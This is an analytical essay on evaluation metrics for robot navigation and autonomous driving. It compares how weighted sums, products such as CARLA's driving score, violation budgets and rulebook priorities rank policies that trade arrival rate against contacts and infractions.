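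They trained both kinds of robot with the same top speeds and tested them on 497 episodes in buildings not used in training. With the same shaped reward, both succeeded in 93 to 94 per cent of episodes. The robot that stops to turn scored higher on SPL (88.4 to 82.8 out of 100) but much lower on SCT (65.8 to 82.2). The same reversal appeared on a physical robot in an apartment, limited to turning at 30 degrees per second. The steering policy averaged 48 seconds and 7.0 m, compared with 74 seconds and 6.8 m for the policy that stops to turn, so it scored higher on SCT and slightly lower on SPL. These averages cover only two routes with three runs each, but the difference in time is large.

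Someone buying a robot should check which robot's dynamics define T. Yokoyama and colleagues used the steering robot's fastest time as T for both policies, which makes the scores comparable. If each robot had its own T, a very slow robot driven perfectly would score 1.

The BARN Challenge, a competition in which robots drive through tight obstacle courses, uses time more cautiously. In the 2022 edition, which *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022) describes, the score for a course was

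s = success × OT / clip(AT, 4·OT, 8·OT)

OT is the time the shortest path would take at the robot's top speed of 2 m/s, and AT is the actual time. The clip function raises any AT below 4·OT to 4·OT and lowers any AT above 8·OT to 8·OT. On a 10 m course OT is 5 seconds, so every successful run under 20 seconds scores 0.25, a run of 30 seconds scores 0.17, and every run over 40 seconds scores 0.125. Averaging more than 0.5 m/s therefore does not raise the score, which removes one reason to race past obstacles. Even a very slow success scores half the maximum, so two of them count as much as one fast success, whereas SCT would keep shrinking towards zero as AT grew.

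The 2024 physical final ranked teams by successful trials and used average time only to break ties. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) reports that the winning team succeeded in all ten trials on the first two courses and failed all five on the hardest one. Another team completed the hardest course three times but did badly on the easier ones. The organisers counted only each team's best three of five trials per course. This rule may suit a competition, but it hides failures that someone deploying the system would want to know about.

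BARN's 2022 score counts any collision as a failure. Xu, Liu and colleagues apply the same rule in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, where they define the problem as maximising the probability of reaching the goal within a time limit and without a collision. Their training reward, however, subtracts only 4 points for a collision, and adds 20 for arrival and 1 per metre of progress. On their 10 m course, a robot that hits one obstacle and then arrives gets about 26 of a possible 30 points, although it has failed by their definition.

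### Ways to count a violation

Many benchmarks record contacts separately from arrival, and the unit used to count contacts can affect which policy looks safer. Suppose two policies each attempt ten deliveries of 200 steps. Policy C completes nine without touching anything, but in the tenth it presses against a wall for 50 steps and never arrives. Policy D always arrives, but on five deliveries it brushes a table leg for one step.

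| Measure | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a contact | 10% | 50% |
| Steps with a contact | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Contact events per episode | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Successful episodes with a contact | 0% | 50% |
| Successful episodes without a contact, out of all episodes | 90% | 50% |

An event is an unbroken run of contact steps, so C's long press against the wall counts once. C looks ten times worse per step but better on every other measure. The number of contact steps tracks how long contact lasts, which is useful when the concern is motor wear or scraped walls. Events are more relevant when the robot might bump into people, since each event may involve a different person. Per-step rates also fall when a robot moves slowly, because the extra steps enlarge the denominator. Counting contacts per delivery or per 100 m of progress avoids this.

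The share of successes with a contact is useful for checking a reported success rate, but it can improve when a policy gets worse. For example, a policy that succeeds only on empty, easy routes will have few contacts among its successes. The measure in the last row of the table avoids this problem because it is a share of all episodes. It equals the success rate multiplied by the share of successes without contact.

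*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader version of this measure called the safe success rate, which is the fraction of episodes in which the robot reaches its destination with no collision, hazard interaction or traffic violation. Hazards are oil, water and things to trip over, and traffic violations include stepping onto a crossing without a walk signal. The benchmark has 36 routes through simulated cities, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, chooses each movement. Eight such models completed 94.4 per cent of their trips, but their safe success rate was 0.7 per cent, or about six of 864 episodes.

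Much of that gap comes from time the models spend choosing a movement. On the hardest setting, the researchers ran the same tasks with the simulated world paused during each decision and with the world still moving:

| Hardest setting | World paused | World moving |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Safe success | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per episode | 3.3 | 40.7 |

About 84 per cent of the collisions in the moving world happened while a model was still computing its next action. Setting the models to reason for longer raised collisions to 62.0 per episode and cut safe success to zero, although success rose slightly to 94.8 per cent. The pause isn't the only difference between the two conditions, because their prompts also differed, and the prompt for the moving world encouraged shorter movements. The absolute collision counts also depend on how the simulated pedestrians walk.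 People on a real pavement would usually step around a stopped robot.

Safe success is easy to explain to a deployer, but it scores a trip with one wet patch and a trip with 60 collisions both as zero. At 0.7 per cent it can't separate the eight models, so Xu, Ren and colleagues compare them by collisions per episode. A model called Inkling had the fewest collisions in the paused world, but one called Fable had the fewest in the moving world.

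### Contacts hidden inside successes

Vision-and-language benchmarks usually report success, SPL and similarity to a reference route, none of which records whether the robot hit anything. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) measured how much contact these metrics miss. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, runs six published agents with their trained weights unchanged on 1,839 episodes of R2R-CE, a standard test set of written directions in scanned buildings. An episode succeeds if the agent declares a stop within 3 m of the goal along the shortest path, and fails if the agent takes 500 actions without stopping.

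The simulator, Habitat, keeps each agent on a navigation mesh, a map of the floor area where its body fits. If a forward step would leave the mesh, the simulator shortens the step, and VLN-SAFE records a contact. The agent then glides along the edge of the obstacle if sliding is on, which is the usual setting, or stays where it is if sliding is off. Pham and colleagues ran every agent with both settings on the same episodes.

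In the results below, a clean success is a success without a contact, and clean successes are reported as a percentage of all episodes. Some of these percentages come from multiplying the success rate by the share of successes without a contact.

| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, no sliding | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, no sliding | Clean success, sliding | Clean success, no sliding |
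|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.7% | 29.1% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% | 34.0% | 28.3% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% | 34.4% | 22.8% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% | 17.8% | 9.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 8.2% |

With sliding, between 38.5 and 56.8 per cent of successes include at least one contact. OmniNav has the highest success rate but also the highest share of successes with contact, and it ranks fourth by clean success. Seq2Seq and CMA, both from 2020, succeed far less often than the newer agents, but their successes are about as clean as ETP-R1's, so agents have improved little at avoiding walls since then.

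In successful episodes with contact, the median first contact comes 32 to 46 per cent of the way through, depending on the agent, so the contacts don't happen only at the destination. ETP-R1 averages five contact steps in such an episode. On RxR-CE, a test set with longer routes and a different simulated body, 79.1 per cent of ETP-R1's successes and 78.3 per cent of ETPNav's include contact.

Turning sliding off lowers success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav falls from 67.5 to 31.4 per cent, behind ETP-R1 and ETPNav. Contact explains much of the loss. Among episodes that succeeded with sliding on, 44 to 91 per cent of those with contact fail with sliding off, compared with 11 to 42 per cent of those without contact. An agent that slid past a door frame now pushes against it until its budget runs out. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed report which setting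 they used, so two published success rates may not be comparable even on the same test set. These results don't establish which setting better predicts a physical robot's performance.

Measuring safety only in successful episodes can be misleading. With sliding off, the average share of StreamVLN's steps with contact rises from 6.8 to 41.4 per cent, and its clean successes fall from 34.4 to 22.8 per cent of episodes. Yet the share of its successes with contact falls from 38.5 to 17.6 per cent, which looks like a large gain in safety, because many episodes with contact have become failures and are no longer counted.

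The method of detecting contact matters as much as the unit. Some evaluation programs can't read the simulator's contact flag, so they infer contact when the agent tries to move forward but barely moves. If the agent slides, it still moves, so this method misses the contact. With sliding on, it classes 77.7 to 87.6 per cent of the episodes with contact as contact-free. For ETP-R1, it finds contact in 6.4 per cent of successful episodes instead of 41.7. The method is still useful for finding agents that are stuck.

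Pham and colleagues then tried to prevent the contacts. They first checked whether the agents' action scores predicted a collision in the next three actions. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the action scores reached between 0.30 and 0.67, while distances from a depth camera reached 0.76 to 0.83 on R2R-CE. An evaluator therefore can't use a policy's apparent confidence in place of measuring contact.

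A guard placed between the policy and the simulator blocks a forward step if the depth camera shows less than 5 cm of clearance, or if the same step has already failed from the same position. It then turns the agent towards a clear direction and returns control to the policy. With sliding off, the guard cut contact steps by 62 to 98 per cent for the five agents tested and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 points. With sliding on, success rates barely changed for the four agents tested, but clean successes rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points, a benefit that success rates alone would not have shown.

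With sliding off, the guard cut OmniNav's contact steps from 18.7 to 7.1 per episode, but contact events rose from 3.4 to 6.3 because one long push against a wall had become several short touches. Pham and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both measures.

The two parts of the guard also affected different measures. On ETP-R1 with sliding off, remembering failed steps alone raised success from 50.5 to 57.6 per cent but left clean successes at 29.1 per cent. The depth check alone raised success only to 52.9 per cent but raised clean successes to 39.2 per cent. A developer who tuned the guard only for success might well have left out the depth camera.

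VLN-SAFE measures contact, and inferring harm from it would take much more information. The flag records only that the mesh shortened a step, not the force, speed or damage, or whether the obstacle was a curtain or a glass cabinet. The buildings contain no moving people, the mesh can leave out objects, and turning on the spot can never register a contact. Nobody has tested the guard on a physical robot. The figures are good evidence that success rates miss a lot of contact, but a deployer can't use them to estimate how many contacts would break something.

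### Violations that involve people

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight principles for robots that move among people. Safety and comfort are separate principles, because a robot can upset someone without touching them. A robot should also make its intentions legible, be polite, follow social norms, anticipate what others will do and take the initiative when two parties block each other. The eighth principle, contextual appropriateness, determines how much the other seven matter at a given moment. For example, a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor may reasonably be less polite than one returning to its charger.

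Only parts of this list have simple measurements. Francis and colleagues recommend several, including the number of collisions with people, the minimum distance to a person, and the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long the robot and a person would take to meet if both kept moving in a straight line at their current speeds. If the delivery robot and a visitor approach each other head-on at 1 m/s each, the time to collision is two seconds when they are 4 m apart. A robot that creeps past someone at a distance of half a metre may have a small minimum distance but no predicted collision. If it instead races towards a person and swerves at 2 m, the minimum distance is comfortable but the time to collision is alarmingly short.

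Another recommended measure, space compliance, is the share of the trajectory during which the nearest person is closer than a chosen threshold, often 0.5 m. Despite the name, a higher value by this definition means more intrusion, so readers should check which direction is better before comparing papers. The threshold also has to suit the place. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a robot half a metre wide can't pass anyone without coming close, so a high value may reflect the corridor more than the policy. Francis and colleagues ask researchers to report such parameters and to publish distributions as well as averages, because a good average can hide a few alarming encounters.

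The violation count also depends on who is walking near the robot during the test. Some contributors to the guidelines had seen robots collide with visitors after a good record around the development team, probably because the developers had learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. A low violation count in a robot's own laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the robot will be safe in a public lobby.

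Some researchers calculate social measures only over successful episodes. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) does this on the grounds that its collision and timeout rates already cover the failures, which would otherwise dominate the comfort measures. That is a fair reason to separate the two, but it creates the same problem as with StreamVLN's contacts. If a robot crowds people until they block its way and then times out, the comfort average excludes that episode, although those people were probably the least comfortable. Yokoyama and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by also comparing policies on the episodes that all of them had completed. A deployer would also want intrusions measured over all episodes.

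Francis and colleagues regard human ratings as the best evidence of social behaviour, although surveys are expensive and hard to repeat. Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, tested how well computed measurements can replace them. They recorded 24 runs of a real robot among people in eight situations, such as passing in a corridor or meeting at a blind turn, and computed 11 measurements for each run, including time to goal, distance to the closest person and time spent in people's intimate and personal space. Seventy people then watched the runs as animations seen from above and rated the robot for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding others. The measurements captured some of what the raters perceived but left out important subjective factors. However, the study probably misses some of what makes people uneasy, because the raters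 weren't physically near the robot and an animation of moving shapes doesn't convey its noise or size.

A newer approach is to train a model to predict the ratings. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) present SN26, a neural network that gives one score to a whole trajectory, in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. Their raters watched videos from above, read a description of the robot's task, and moved a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". The final dataset has 4,402 rated trajectories, most of them simulated. The network receives the robot's motion, whether it reached the goal, its collisions, its distances to people and objects, and the efficiency of its path. It also receives the task description, which a language model converts into numbers, so the same close pass can score differently for a robot carrying urgent medical equipment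 than for one on its way to recharge.

SN26 is close to a ready-made task utility, since it combines arrival, efficiency and manners in one number. But the network learns the trade-offs between them from the raters, and nobody can read those trade-offs off as they could from a written formula, so the choice of raters matters a good deal. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues kept 22 of 49 participants. They dropped some for not finishing the control questions or for contradicting themselves, and others for scores too far from the group's average. This reduces noise, but it may also remove people who mind robots more than most, whose views a deployer might particularly want. The dataset also covers only indoor areas between 6 and 10 m on a side, so the network has not learned to score a delivery along a 20 m corridor.

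## Combining the measurements into one utility

Policy A, from the earlier example, arrives in 95 per cent of episodes and touches a person or object in 20 per cent. Policy B arrives in 88 per cent and has contact in 1 per cent. Suppose a third candidate, policy E, arrives in 91 per cent and has contact in 12 per cent. None of the three beats another on both arrival and contact, so their ranking depends on how the evaluator combines the two measures. Designers mostly use a weighted sum, a product, a limit on violations or an order of priority, and any of the three policies can rank first under at least one of these methods. How contacts are detected affects the results of all four methods, but the examples below take the measured rates as given.

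### Weighted sums and the break-even weight

The simplest utility subtracts a fixed charge for each episode with a contact:

J = arrival rate − c × contact rate

The weight c is the number of deliveries that one contact cancels out. Kim and colleagues' dollar margin for sidewalk robots is also a weighted sum, with more terms and with prices as the weights.

Policies A and B tie at a weight of about 0.37, which lies between the 0.25 implied by their training reward and the 1 used in the utility. For any two policies, the weight at which they tie is

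c* = (arrival of A − arrival of B) / (contact of A − contact of B)

Evaluators should report this break-even weight beside the scores. Few deployers could say whether a contact is as bad as losing 0.6 deliveries or 2, but many could be confident that it is worse than losing 0.37, which is enough to choose B. If one policy has both more arrivals and fewer contacts, it is better at any positive weight, so there is no positive break-even weight.

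The break-even weight also shows how sensitive a ranking is to small changes in the measurements. If A had arrived in 93 per cent of episodes instead of 95, the break-even weight would fall to 0.05/0.19, or 0.26, and the two policies would score almost equally for a deployer who had chosen a weight of 0.25. With two kinds of violation, the break-even weight becomes a line of weight pairs. If A also crowds people in 10 more episodes per hundred than B does, B has the higher utility whenever 19c₁ + 10c₂ is more than 7, where c₁ is the weight of a contact and c₂ the weight of crowding.

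A weighted sum fixes the rate at which one measurement trades off against another. The twentieth contact lowers the utility as much as the first, and enough extra deliveries can offset any harm. Suppose a designer sets the weight of an injury at 10 deliveries, which may seem severe. Over 100,000 attempts, a policy that causes 100 more injuries than another still ranks higher if it makes 1,001 more deliveries.

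No weight puts policy E first. At the weight where A and B tie, both score 0.876 and E scores 0.866. E trails A at any lower weight and B at any higher one. A deployer whose insurer accepts contact in up to 15 per cent of deliveries might still want E, since A exceeds that limit and B delivers less than E.

### Products and CARLA's driving score

When the measurements are multiplied together, a violation reduces the score in proportion to what the trip achieved. SPL, for example, multiplies success by a path ratio. The best-known example that includes safety is the driving score used by the Leaderboard for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The Leaderboard is a public contest in which driving software follows set routes through simulated towns. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score of a route as the percentage of the route completed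 times an infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor for each infraction. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the factors, which include 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

A completed route with one pedestrian collision therefore scores 50, the same as a faultless drive that ends halfway. Each further infraction also lowers the score by less than the one before. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40 points, the second by 24 and the third by 14.4.

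The product also creates an incentive to stop. Suppose a car commits k infractions per kilometre, each with factor p, on a route of L kilometres. After x kilometres its score is

S(x) = 100 · (x/L) · p^(kx)

The completed share grows in proportion to distance, while the penalty shrinks exponentially. Setting the derivative of ln S to zero gives 1/x + k ln p = 0, so the score peaks at

x* = 1 / (k · ln(1/p))

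With one vehicle collision every 2 km, k is 0.5 and p is 0.6, so the score peaks at about 3.9 km. On a 10 km route, a car that stops there scores about 14.4 out of 100. If it finishes, it has five collisions and scores 100 × 0.6⁵, or 7.8. Route length does not affect the best stopping distance, as long as the route is longer than x*.

This derivation assumes that collisions are evenly spaced along the road. If they happen at random at the same average rate (a Poisson process), the average penalty after x kilometres is e^(−k(1−p)x), and the peak moves to 5 km. Stopping there scores 18.4 on average and finishing scores 13.5, so randomness weakens the incentive to stop early but does not remove it.

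### Cars that stopped to win

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) describe finding and exploiting this fault while competing in the 2024 CARLA Challenge. They summarised a car's infractions in a coefficient I, the factor by which its penalty multiplier shrinks per kilometre. For routes of about 10.3 km, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907. A car falls below that level if it hits another vehicle more than about once every 5 km. Their driving model, TransFuser++, had an estimated I of 0.43, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km. Because the estimate was rough, they set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km.

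They also measured the effect on 20 long public routes, where the stopping version halted after about a kilometre:

| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 5.10 |
| Test town left out | No | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| Test town left out | Yes | 10.9% | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by 5.3 in the first pair and 3.5 in the second, although the driving did not improve. The full-distance rows are also misleading. The model that had trained on the test town drove further but scored slightly lower than the model that had not, because it had more incidents along the way.

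Renz and colleagues, whose entry won the 2024 challenge, found the same sensitivity. They submitted an earlier version of their model with four stopping thresholds and received official scores of 3.93, 4.49, 6.87 and 6.35 as the threshold rose. Some of the variation may be noise, since Zimmerlin and colleagues saw the scores of identical cars differ by more than a point between submissions. But the gap of almost three points is as large as the differences between competing teams in the same results table. Because no good entry completed more than 18.1 per cent of the distance, Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all of them stopped early, deliberately or not. That is plausible, although a car that crashes and gets stuck after 2 km would also show a low completion percentage.

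### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score, which multiplies route completion by the coefficient I instead of by the accumulated penalty:

normalised score = 100 · (x/L) · I

At a constant infraction rate, I stays the same, so the score rises linearly with distance until the end of the route. In the example with a collision every 2 km, I is 0.6^0.5, or 0.77. A policy that finishes the route scores 77, and one that stops at 3.9 km scores 30.

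A drawback of dividing infractions by distance is that one serious event lowers the score less on a longer route. Hitting one pedestrian halves the score on a 1 km route, but on a 10 km route the score keeps 0.5^0.1, or 93 per cent, of its value. Zimmerlin and colleagues note that scores rise overall and suggest harsher factors to compensate. In their tests they cut every factor to a fifth, which changes the factor for a pedestrian collision from 0.5 to 0.1. One such collision in 10 km then leaves 79 per cent of the score. A deployer who cares about people hit per trip may still find this too lenient.

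The Leaderboard's organisers chose a different repair. In March 2025 the CARLA Leaderboard moved to version 2.1, explaining that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop instead of trying to complete the route. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* keeps the product but replaces the penalty with

P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼ · nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for that type. The organisers call the new penalty linear, although only its denominator is. The coefficients keep the price of a first infraction almost unchanged:

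| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Penalty in 2.1 after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The new rule changes the effect of later collisions. After five vehicle collisions, the penalty is 0.078 under the old rule and 1/(1 + 3.5), or 0.22, under the new one.

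To test whether the new rule rewards finishing, take the same car with a constant rate of k infractions per kilometre. Its score after x kilometres is

S(x) = 100 · (x/L) / (1 + ckx)

and the derivative is (100/L) / (1 + ckx)², which is always positive. The car with a collision every 2 km scores 16.5 if it stops at 3.9 km and 22.2 if it finishes. Driving on pays at any constant rate, although by the end of the route an extra kilometre adds only half a point.

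A car that can foresee a particular collision may still score higher by stopping. Suppose it has driven 9 km of a 10 km route without a fault, and it always hits another vehicle at the last junction. It scores 90 if it stops and 59 if it goes on. The revised rule hardly changes this incentive. A faultless car facing such a collision gains from stopping once it is past 59 per cent of the route, compared with 60 per cent under the old rule. A real car that foresaw a collision ought to stop too, so the incentive is a problem mainly for a contest meant to compare how well cars handle the whole route.

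The new formula also penalizes later harm only lightly. On a completed route, hitting a pedestrian lowers an otherwise faultless car's score from 100 to 50, but it lowers the score of a car that has already hit five vehicles only from 22 to 18. The old rule would have halved the second car's score.

Both versions can penalize one mistake twice. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, point out that many timeouts and blocked cars on these routes result directly from a collision. In version 2.1, a scenario timeout has a coefficient of 0.4. If a vehicle collision causes a timeout, the penalty factor is 1/2.1, or 0.48, instead of 0.59 for the collision alone. Anyone who combines event counts into a product or a sum needs to decide whether to count a consequence separately from its cause.

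### Factors of zero

Designers sometimes combine the two constructions by multiplying a weighted average of qualities such as punctuality and comfort by a few factors that drop to zero for the worst violations. A delivery that hits someone then scores zero, while a late one only loses part of its score.

Multiplying a delivery's score by zero after a contact cancels the score for that trip but does not rule out policies that make contact. Suppose contacts are as common in successful trips as in failed ones. Policy B then averages 0.88 × 0.99, or 0.871. A policy that arrives in 99 per cent of trips and has contact in 10 per cent averages 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891, and ranks above B even though it has contact in ten times as many trips.

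The reason is that averaging turns a product back into something close to a sum. If each trip has at most one contact, and a contact multiplies the trip's score by p, the average is

arrival rate − (1 − p) × arrival rate × contact rate

so the factor acts like a weight of (1 − p) times the arrival rate. CARLA's old factor of 0.6 for a vehicle would give policies A and B weights of 0.38 and 0.35, on either side of the break-even weight, and the two policies would nearly tie at 0.874 and 0.876. Even a factor of zero gives a weight below 1. A designer who considers a contact worse than a lost delivery cannot express that with a factor between 0 and 1, and has to use a sum with a larger weight or a separate limit.

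### A budget for violations

The usual way to set a limit is to maximise performance among the policies that stay within a violation budget d:

maximise arrival rate, subject to contact rate ≤ d

With a budget of 5 per cent, only B qualifies. With 15 per cent, E also qualifies and ranks first because it arrives more often. With 25 per cent, A ranks first. With 0.5 per cent, none of the three qualifies, so the construction gives no ranking. The construction also ignores differences in violation rate within the budget. Under a 15 per cent budget, it treats a robot with contact in 14.9 per cent of its deliveries as being as acceptable as one that never makes contact.

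Safe reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that trains policies under explicit limits on harm, uses this construction in many of its benchmarks. A recent one comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*. In its Point Goal task, a small rolling robot collects goals that reappear elsewhere in an arena. At the easiest level, the arena contains 12 hazard zones that the robot can drive through, at a cost that grows with how deep it goes. The benchmark calls a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. Four of the eight training methods on that level ended as follows:

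| Method | How it treats cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update of the policy | 37.2 | 25.1 |
| PPO | Ignores it | 36.6 | 100.4 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a weight on cost during training | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 27.1 | 10.2 |

At the standard budget of 25, PPOLag ranks first among the eight methods. FOCOPS earns more reward but exceeds the budget by 0.1. If the same trained policies were evaluated with a budget of 35, FOCOPS would rank first. With a budget of 15, only PPOCost would stay within it. Tomilin and colleagues used these three budgets in a separate experiment with PPOLag, so none is unusual.

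The miss of 0.1 is too small to be meaningful, because with ten training runs per method, the uncertainty on this task is around 5 per cent of the mean, or more than one unit of cost. In another set of three shorter runs with the same settings, FOCOPS averaged 24.8 and would have passed. With a sharp budget, a negligible difference in cost can change which method wins, so evaluators should publish the costs as well as the verdict of safe or unsafe.

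Rescoring finished policies is reasonable for someone choosing among them, but it is unfair to the training methods, because most of them aimed for a cost budget of 25 and would have produced different policies under another budget. When Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, its cost followed the budget in every task. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

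PPOLag applies its budget through a weighted sum, training on reward minus a weight times cost and raising the weight while the cost is over budget. PPOCost keeps the weight fixed at 1, which gave a cost of 10.2 in Point Goal but 150.8 in Point Push, where the robot has to push a block to the goal. A designer who fixes the weight can't also set the amount of harm, and setting a budget instead means accepting whatever weight it implies.

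For policies A and B, that implied weight is the break-even weight. An operator with a budget of 15 per cent could use A for 74 per cent of deliveries, chosen at random, and B for the rest. Contacts would average 15 per cent and arrivals 93.2 per cent, which beats E. Each extra percentage point of contact that the budget allows raises arrivals by 7/19, or 0.37, of a percentage point. The mixture is optimal on paper, but an operator might find it hard to explain to an injured visitor that the policy with more contacts had been assigned at random.

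A budget can also be too loose to have any effect. In two of the eight CRAX tasks at the easiest level, even PPO, which ignores cost, ended within the limit, so reward alone decided the ranking. A budget on average cost also permits rare disasters. A policy with no cost in 19 episodes and a cost of 480 in the twentieth averages 24 and passes. The formal problem in CRAX requires the expected cost to stay within budget from every starting state, but the test averages over 128 episodes, so a policy can pass even if it regularly exceeds the budget from one starting state. Tomilin and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as limits on the probability of a violation or on the cost of each step, but did not test them.

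The reward in CRAX includes payments for progress, so a deployer who borrows this construction should put success in its place.

### Priority order and rulebooks

A budget treats safety as a threshold. A priority order instead compares policies on the most important measure first and uses the next only to break ties. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) generalised this idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

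In the rulebook scheme, a rule is a function that gives each trajectory a violation score of zero or more. One rule might count the seconds spent above the speed limit, and another the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The scores are graded because a car sometimes has to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them, though some pairs of rules may be unranked.

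Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less than y does. These comparisons form a pre-order, so they are never circular but may leave some pairs of trajectories unranked.

Censi and colleagues illustrate it with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Length |
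|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: straight ahead | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second |
| c: swerves out of the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Third |
| d: swerves more widely | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

Not being blocked has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Clearance and lane keeping lie between them, with no priority between the two. Trajectories b, c and d all beat a, because each is better on the top rule and worse only in length. Trajectory c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. The rulebook does not rank b against c, because b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and neither is better on the top rule.

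If the designer then ranks lane keeping above clearance, the order becomes b, c, d, a, and the opposite ranking gives c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues prove that adding priorities like this never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the rule order and let each manufacturer or city settle the rest. New rules are safe to add only at the bottom of the rule order, and weighted sums are allowed only between rules of equal rank.

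Leaving a pair unranked accurately records that nobody has decided, but a deployer with two candidates eventually has to decide. A rulebook also ranks single trajectories, whereas a policy produces a distribution of them. One way to extend it to policies is to average each rule's violations over many episodes and compare the averages in order of priority. If avoiding contact takes priority over arrival, B beats E and E beats A, but a robot that never leaves its charging station beats all three. Reversing the priority makes A win, however many people it touches.

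Splitting contacts by severity helps. If injuries take priority over arrivals, and arrivals over brushes against furniture, the parked robot ranks below any robot that delivers without injuring anyone. But a robot that injures one person in a million deliveries still ranks below the parked one, because under strict priority no number of deliveries can compensate for an injury. Strict priority has the opposite flaw from the weighted sum, which lets enough deliveries compensate for anything.

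Measured averages are almost never exactly equal, so the lower-priority rules would rarely matter. Rounding the top measures into fixed bands, such as whole percentage points of contact, creates ties that arrival rate can break. Treating any two values within half a percentage point as tied can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three policies have contact rates of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 per cent, and the policies with more contact also arrive more often. The second then beats the first on arrival, the third beats the second on arrival, and the first beats the third on contact.

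### One number or several

The three delivery policies show how much depends on the construction:

| Construction | Setting | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A contact costs 0.25 of a delivery | A |
| Weighted sum | A contact costs one delivery | B |
| Product | A contact halves the trip's score | B |
| Budget | Contact in at most 15% of episodes | E |
| Priority | Arrival first, then contact | A |

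This is a strong reason to publish the vector of separate measurements. Readers can then apply their own weights or limits. Even without weights, they can discard any policy that another one beats on every measure. In the Point Goal results, for example, FOCOPS earned more reward than PPO at a quarter of the cost, so a reader who accepts those two measures has no reason to prefer PPO.

A single number can also hide what a deployer most wants to know. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz trained a driving policy to imitate a rule-based expert (*PlanT 2.0*, 2025). On a set of medium-length CARLA routes, the policy had a higher driving score than the expert (74.7 against 73), but it completed less of the distance (98.8 per cent against 100) and had a worse pedestrian-collision figure (0.03 against 0.00). The policy must have done better on some other infraction, which the published comparison leaves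 out. The expert's figures also come from a different paper, so the small difference in driving score may not mean much.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* makes the related criticism that existing measures generally cannot compare how severe different failures are. It proposes assessing lane position, weaving, speed and collisions as different aspects of driving.

A single number is useful because a deployer has to choose one policy, as does any program that compares hundreds of saved policies. A long list of measurements rarely identifies a clear winner. If ten measures were unrelated, one of two policies would beat the other on all ten in only about 1 pair in 512. Someone will then pick a winner by an unstated rule, possibly after seeing which rule favours the policy they prefer. Writing down a formula before the test prevents this and lets others criticise the trade-off.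 CARLA's fault was found partly because its formula was public and simple enough to differentiate.

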